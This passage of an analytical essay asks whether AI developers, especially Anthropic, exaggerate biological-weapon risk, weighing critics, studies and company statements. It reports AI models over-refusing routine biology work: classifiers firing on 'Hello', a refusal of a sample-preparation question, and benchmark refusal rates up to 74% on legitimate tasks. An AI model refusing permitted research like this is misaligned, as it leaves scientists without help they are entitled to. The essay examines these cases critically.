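The critics have interests of their own. Meta was giving away its models' weights when LeCun first made the accusation, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. LeCun and Sacks were also talking about AI risk in general, or about cyberattacks. They explained why a company might exaggerate, but neither pointed to a biological test that a company had misread.

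### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded a week after Sacks's post. He wrote that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and Amodei wrote that damaging them "makes no sense for us".

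Sacks repeated the accusation on a podcast in August 2026. Amodei responded that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. If Baker is right, developers who raise alarm to promote themselves also hurt their own business.

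Amodei wrote in a July post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated banning open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He was particularly worried about biology because an attacker might be able to make a weapon quickly from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

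The exemption is good evidence against the cruder charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups. It doesn't address the complaint about open models. A test result that showed danger would stop the release of an open model, while a closed developer could add safeguards and still sell its model. Anthropic would therefore gain from mandatory tests even if it proposed them for sincere reasons.

### The evidence in 2024

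Someone can think the risk is exaggerated without accusing anybody of bad faith. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research and found it thin and often speculative. They found only four studies in which people used language models to plan an attack. One had no comparison with the internet, and Gryphon Scientific had taken part in the other three. All four dealt with information and planning, which are early steps in making and using a weapon. They knew of no study that had tested whether better information made the later steps more likely to succeed.

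Peppin and colleagues also judged that specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures, posed limited danger, because the tools were unreliable outside simulations, required real expertise and lacked good data. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

The paper was right about how little evidence there was. But it also concluded that current language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, and the three trials with a comparison group could not support that conclusion. OpenAI's and RAND's trials were too small, and Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying whether it was statistically significant. Several of the paper's authors, including the first and last, worked for the AI developer Cohere, and another worked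 for its competitor Mistral. Both companies would bear the cost of new rules. Many of the other authors, however, came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

Anthropic's later planning trial and the work of Zhang and colleagues found large gains on written tasks, so the claim that models add little to what people can find on the internet is out of date. Anthropic presented its own result in 2025 as an update to RAND's. The eight-week laboratory trial then tested the link that Peppin and colleagues had found missing, and its uncertain result is fairly consistent with their emphasis on physical work. Their view of specialised models has held up less well. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using one to design a synthetic virus, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

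Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. So the concern extends well beyond companies with models to sell. But the survey only measures opinion, and some of these experts may have formed theirs partly from the companies' warnings.

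### What biologists complained about

In 2026 many biologists felt the effect of these warnings when models refused their requests. Fable 5 passed the question "What are mitochondria" to a weaker model, and a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling found that the model's biology classifier reacted to sessions containing only the word "Hello", according to Silicon Canals.

The problem continued after Fable 5 launched. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick on the blog bede.im, describes asking several models about a way of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, gave the two best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. The test used only one question and one grader,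 but it illustrates how a refusal can send a legitimate researcher to a competitor without keeping the information from anyone.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* used 61 routine research tasks and 46 that imitated threats, all written by fourteen experts. Depending on the model, models refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the imitated threats. When testers simply asked for the work, models refused legitimate research more often than the imitated threats. Refusals are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a request is, and a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model is dangerous. But over-blocking does not show that a company exaggerates the risk, because a crude classifier would explain it equally well.

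The anonymous biologist's deeper objection was that biology is held back by slow experiments, which no amount of intelligence or reasoning can replace. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) similarly describes the gap between computation and laboratory work as "a significant constraint", and Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) names turning a digital design into a working protein as the largest barrier.

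A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that planning takes 20% of a project's time and laboratory work takes 80%. If a model makes the planning 36 times faster, as graders' estimates implied for Anthropic's plant exercise, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/36) ≈ 1.24

If better plans also halve the number of experiments, the factor rises to about 2.5. Neither figure applies to someone who could not have planned the project at all and might succeed only with the model's help.

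The biologist's main example was drug discovery, where researchers search an enormous number of possible molecules for one that works. That argument applies reasonably well to novel weapons but much less to known ones, because those have already been discovered.

The essay also complained that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's biosecurity tests. The author instead spent about an hour checking BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available, and found what looked like several wrong answer keys, but conceded that some of these criticisms might be mistaken. If the secret tests have similar faults, the faults probably make models look less capable, so they would not support the charge that developers exaggerate risk. A model that knew 90% of the answers would score only about 81% if one key in ten were wrong, which could put it below a fixed cut-off.

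### Exaggeration, caution and haste

A company that adds safeguards even when danger is unlikely will raise many false alarms. Suppose every model with a precautionary rating has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Then about 19 in 20 of these models will turn out to be harmless, although the company may have been right to give all of them the rating. Critics therefore can't show that a company exaggerated the risk just by pointing to a model that turned out to be harmless.

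Actions that a company would be likely to take for one reason but not another are more useful evidence. Anthropic has done everything in the left-hand column.

| Action | If it wanted to exaggerate | If it was cautious | If it was hurrying to release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a laboratory pilot that found no uplift | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Add safeguards without proof of danger | Likely | Likely | Only if they were ready or cheap |
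| Block nearly all biology questions at launch | Possible, but costly | Likely | Only to avoid a delay |
| Raise a threshold after a model met its wording | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

The last action, rewriting the novel-weapons threshold, is the hardest to reconcile with exaggeration. A company that wanted to frighten people could have announced that Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the original threshold. A company in a hurry to release the model would have rewritten the threshold, and so would one that thought the original was badly drafted.

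The pilot is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic published it in an article about why biological risk deserves attention, and used the control group's success to suggest that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. Anthropic's support for the eight-week trial is stronger evidence because the trial was preregistered, so a disappointing result would have been difficult to hide.

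The safeguards are consistent with both caution and a hurry to release the model. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because the safeguards kept interrupting them (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). But the broad block also let Anthropic launch Fable 5 sooner.

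At least one claim looks exaggerated. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". To show that, Anthropic would have to compare the model with the alternatives, including other companies' models, and it reported no such comparison for its June planning exercises in biology. Anthropic made the claim while explaining to frustrated customers why it had blocked their questions, a situation in which a company benefits from making the danger sound definite.

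OpenAI's record gives less support to the argument that developers exaggerate biological risk, because OpenAI could have interpreted its results for GPT-4, o1 and o3 as more alarming than it did.

### Alarm in general, reassurance about the product

A company can have reasons both to overstate the danger of AI in its public warnings and to understate it when rating its own models. A warning about AI in general may win political support and attract talented employees who are worried about the technology, and it applies to every developer without necessarily changing any product. A finding that a particular model is dangerous can require new safeguards, delay its release or drive away customers. Nobody has to plan this inconsistency, because the people who write about policy may not be the ones who defend a launch.

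Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up about 5 in every 1,000 that Anthropic published that year, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, citing methods of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic had to suspend access worldwide. DW reported that the company called the problems minor and overblown, and said that rival models had them too. Critics said that Anthropic had helped to bring the ban on itself. If they are right, its warnings carried a commercial risk, though they could still have been a commercial strategy that misfired.

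A developer can honestly warn that AI could help people make biological weapons and also say that its own model is safe to release. The model may be dangerous without safeguards but acceptably safe with them, or harmless today but likely to have a dangerous successor. Anthropic's September report on misuse drew a sensible distinction when it described the cases it had found as evidence that state-linked scientists wanted such help, not that Claude was making an attack imminent.

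Evidence that can support either message is harder to treat even-handedly. In 2025 Anthropic used written plans to argue that models could plausibly help a non-expert attacker. In April 2026, after the New York Times reported on dangerous answers that chatbots had given to scientists, Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, stressed the "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Both points are correct, but a company could still mislead people by making the first only when arguing for rules and the second only when defending its products.
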